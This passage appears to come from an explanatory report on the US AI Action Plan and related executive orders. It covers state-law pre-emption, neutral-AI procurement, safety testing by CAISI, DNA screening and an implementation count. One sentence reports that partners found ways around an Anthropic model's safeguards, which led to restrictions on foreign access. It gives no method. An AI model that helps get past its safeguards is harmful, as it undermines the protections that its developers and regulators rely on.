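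The House Science Committee summarises the three accompanying orders, which do bind agencies, as follows:

- **Exports:** the Commerce Department, the State Department and OSTP must run a programme that supports exports of American AI technology, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.
- **Data centre permits:** agencies must ease federal permitting and identify projects to support financially. The thresholds include an electric load above 100 megawatts or $500 million from the main sponsor.
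- **"Woke AI":** agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The orders on exports and permits have produced few finished results. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), Commerce had received 78 export applications by 27 August 2026 but had not publicly named any priority packages. An expansion of a QTS data centre in Richmond became the first data centre project to enter FAST-41, a federal process for coordinating permits, but the Wilson Center found no evidence yet that permitting had become faster.

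Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* makes the same distinction between the executive orders and the plan. The orders set targets and timelines and assign responsibility, but it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the plan's recommendations.

### Whether it bans state AI laws

Shortly before publication, Reuters reported from a summary of the draft that the White House would bar states with tough AI rules from receiving federal AI funding. The published text is softer. Its introduction to the objective on regulation opposes sending AI-related federal money to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but adds in the same sentence that states should remain free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much.

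The recommended action is milder still. OMB would work with agencies so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary funds, which an agency has some freedom to allocate. Agencies should limit the funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award", and only as far as existing law allows. A state with strict rules on hiring algorithms could presumably still receive a grant for AI in weather forecasting, since those rules would not make the grant less effective.

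The plan doesn't ban state AI laws or automatically cut off funding to states that have them. But states with "burdensome" AI rules could lose some federal funding, and the plan doesn't define "burdensome," which leaves agencies a lot of discretion. Under a separate action, the FCC would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under communications law.

The plan could not ban state AI laws by itself. Congress can override state law by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.

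### What Order 14365 added

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which went much further than the plan. Headlines reported that he had "blocked states from passing AI laws", and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected that he had no power to do so. The text of the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeals no state law. It directs federal agencies to put pressure on states in several ways:

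| Means | The plan | Order 14365 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | None | A Justice Department task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws |
| List of state laws | None | Commerce to identify "onerous" laws within 90 days |
| Broadband money | Not mentioned | States with listed laws to lose part of it, as far as federal law allows |
| Other discretionary grants | Agencies consider a state's rules | Agencies decide whether they can require states not to pass or enforce conflicting laws |
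| FCC | Evaluate whether state rules interfere with its work | Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state ones |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Review its own past cases | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws |

The order also directed two White House advisers to draft legislation for a national standard. Their draft could not propose overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

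Several of these steps are late or incomplete. The 90-day deadline for the Commerce list was 11 March 2026, but neither the Associated Press in June nor Broadband Breakfast in November mentions a published list. The FCC's time limit starts only when the list is published. The FTC's statement was due the same day as the list. The commission voted on 1 July to seek comments on a draft, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) still called it a proposal on 29 November.

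The broadband money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which funds internet connections through the states. The order targets what remains after construction costs. In June the official in charge, Arielle Roth, told Congress that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed funds would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September her agency directed some of the remaining money, by then put at $21 billion, to homes and businesses that still lacked service. A day later it said that more guidance was not coming right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. The delay also affected states with few AI rules.

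Accounts of the lawsuits conflict. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (14 June 2026), found no indication from the White House that it had gone to court against a state's AI law or withheld money. But Broadband Breakfast refers to suits over Colorado's AI law by both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from Addicting Info, says that xAI sued in April 2026 and the department joined the case. The Associated Press may not have counted the department's intervention in a company's lawsuit.

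Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. The pressure may have contributed, although industry had criticised the old law for two years and the state had already delayed it.

Elsewhere, the order does not seem to have discouraged legislators. The Associated Press cites a policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum who said states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills by Republicans.

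As of late November, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective than the bill. That version is more likely to advance in the House because Democrats take control there in January 2027.

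### Whether AI must be politically neutral

One sentence in the plan's introduction could be read this way: "our AI systems must be free from ideological bias". The introduction does not specify whose systems "our" refers to. The corresponding action is much narrower, recommending new purchasing guidelines under which the government contracts only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

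This is a condition for selling to the government. A company that does not want federal contracts can sell private customers a model with any political slant. The condition could still affect those customers, since a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for federal agencies.

The plan and the order on "woke AI" also differ. The plan's wording covers developers and "their systems", so an agency could read it as excluding a company because of a model it sells only to the public. The order covers the models that agencies buy. Developers can comply with its neutrality principle fairly easily by releasing certain information about the model, such as its evaluations, which makes the principle closer to a disclosure rule than to a test of political balance.

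The administration has since applied the theme beyond purchasing. Order 14365 objects that a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to produce false results, and it asks the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that require changes to "truthful outputs". If the FTC adopts its draft, it will have taken a position on models sold to private customers. But the order targets state laws and does not tell developers to make their models neutral.

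### Whether it ignores safety

The plan's vocabulary helps to explain this criticism. The word "safety" appears in the body of the plan only in the compound "safety-critical", and the government had removed the word from the AI Safety Institute's name a month before publication. The plan does discuss many safety risks, but it describes them as matters of security, reliability or evaluation.

In its objective on interpretability, America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" (frontier systems are the most advanced ones). According to the plan, this makes a model's behaviour hard to predict and its use risky where lives are at stake. The plan also recommends research on keeping AI systems under control and making them resistant to attack. The stated reason is mainly military, as better understanding would let the United States use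 AI more fully in national security.

Another objective deals with misuse. The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", including cyberattacks and help with developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It says CAISI should work with developers to test frontier models for these risks, and should examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malign influence.

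Someone could try to build a dangerous virus using synthetic genetic material ordered from a commercial supplier. In its most demanding safety measure, the plan recommends that every research institution with federal funding use suppliers that check the requested sequences and verify their customers. It recommends enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and creating a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

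These passages address safety, so a better criticism of the plan is that it places no safety duties on AI developers, not that it ignores safety. The tests take place "in partnership with" the companies, and no action in the plan would require a company to test a model, publish the results or delay a release. The one clear safety requirement applies to users of synthetic DNA. The plan also does not say what should happen if CAISI finds a serious danger in an American model.

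Progress has been uneven. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also published a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The Wilson Center could not find evidence of how agencies use the findings. On DNA, it found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the information-sharing system. A 2024 framework still applies, and it relies on suppliers attesting that they follow the rules.

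The administration has continued to prefer voluntary arrangements for American models. The official site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists an executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI and security. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes what seems to be the same order, which asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

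On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the AI industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

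The government has used compulsion at least once. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted foreign users' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. It used export controls, which the plan discusses mainly in connection with chips.

### Whether it changed the federal risk framework

The plan recommends that NIST "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. Some accounts say the plan removed those references, but only NIST can change the framework. The framework is voluntary, so companies could keep managing the same risks after a revision.

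The White House asked NIST to make the deletions, but there is no clear public sign that NIST has done so. In January 2026 the House Science Committee's staff still described the change as something the plan "encourages". The Wilson Center's account of progress up to late August mentions other work by NIST but not this revision. NIST could have prepared a new version without announcing it.

### How many actions agencies have carried out

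The best available count is the Wilson Center's. It assessed all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026 and required publicly verifiable evidence of progress:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" means that the administration has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a purchasing system, whether or not it has had the intended effect. Work may have been done on actions marked "not publicly verifiable", because some of the plan's actions involve intelligence agencies, which would have good reasons not to publish their work.

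Other summaries are consistent with this count but less precise. GovCIO's *One Year Later* (July 2026), for example, reports that several recommendations have become working programmes.

The Wilson Center found that departments had done best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and had made less progress on work that depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments. For example, agencies had selected federal sites for data centres and opened a $1.9 billion funding round for grid upgrades, but the public record did not yet show that the plan had produced a completed data centre or additional power.

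The plan's proposals on computing power for researchers show why so many of its recommendations count as partly implemented. The National Science Foundation reports that its shared research resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The plan also recommended a financial market where start-ups and academics could buy computing time the way traders buy commodities, but the government has not created one. In August 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to finance computing infrastructure privately.
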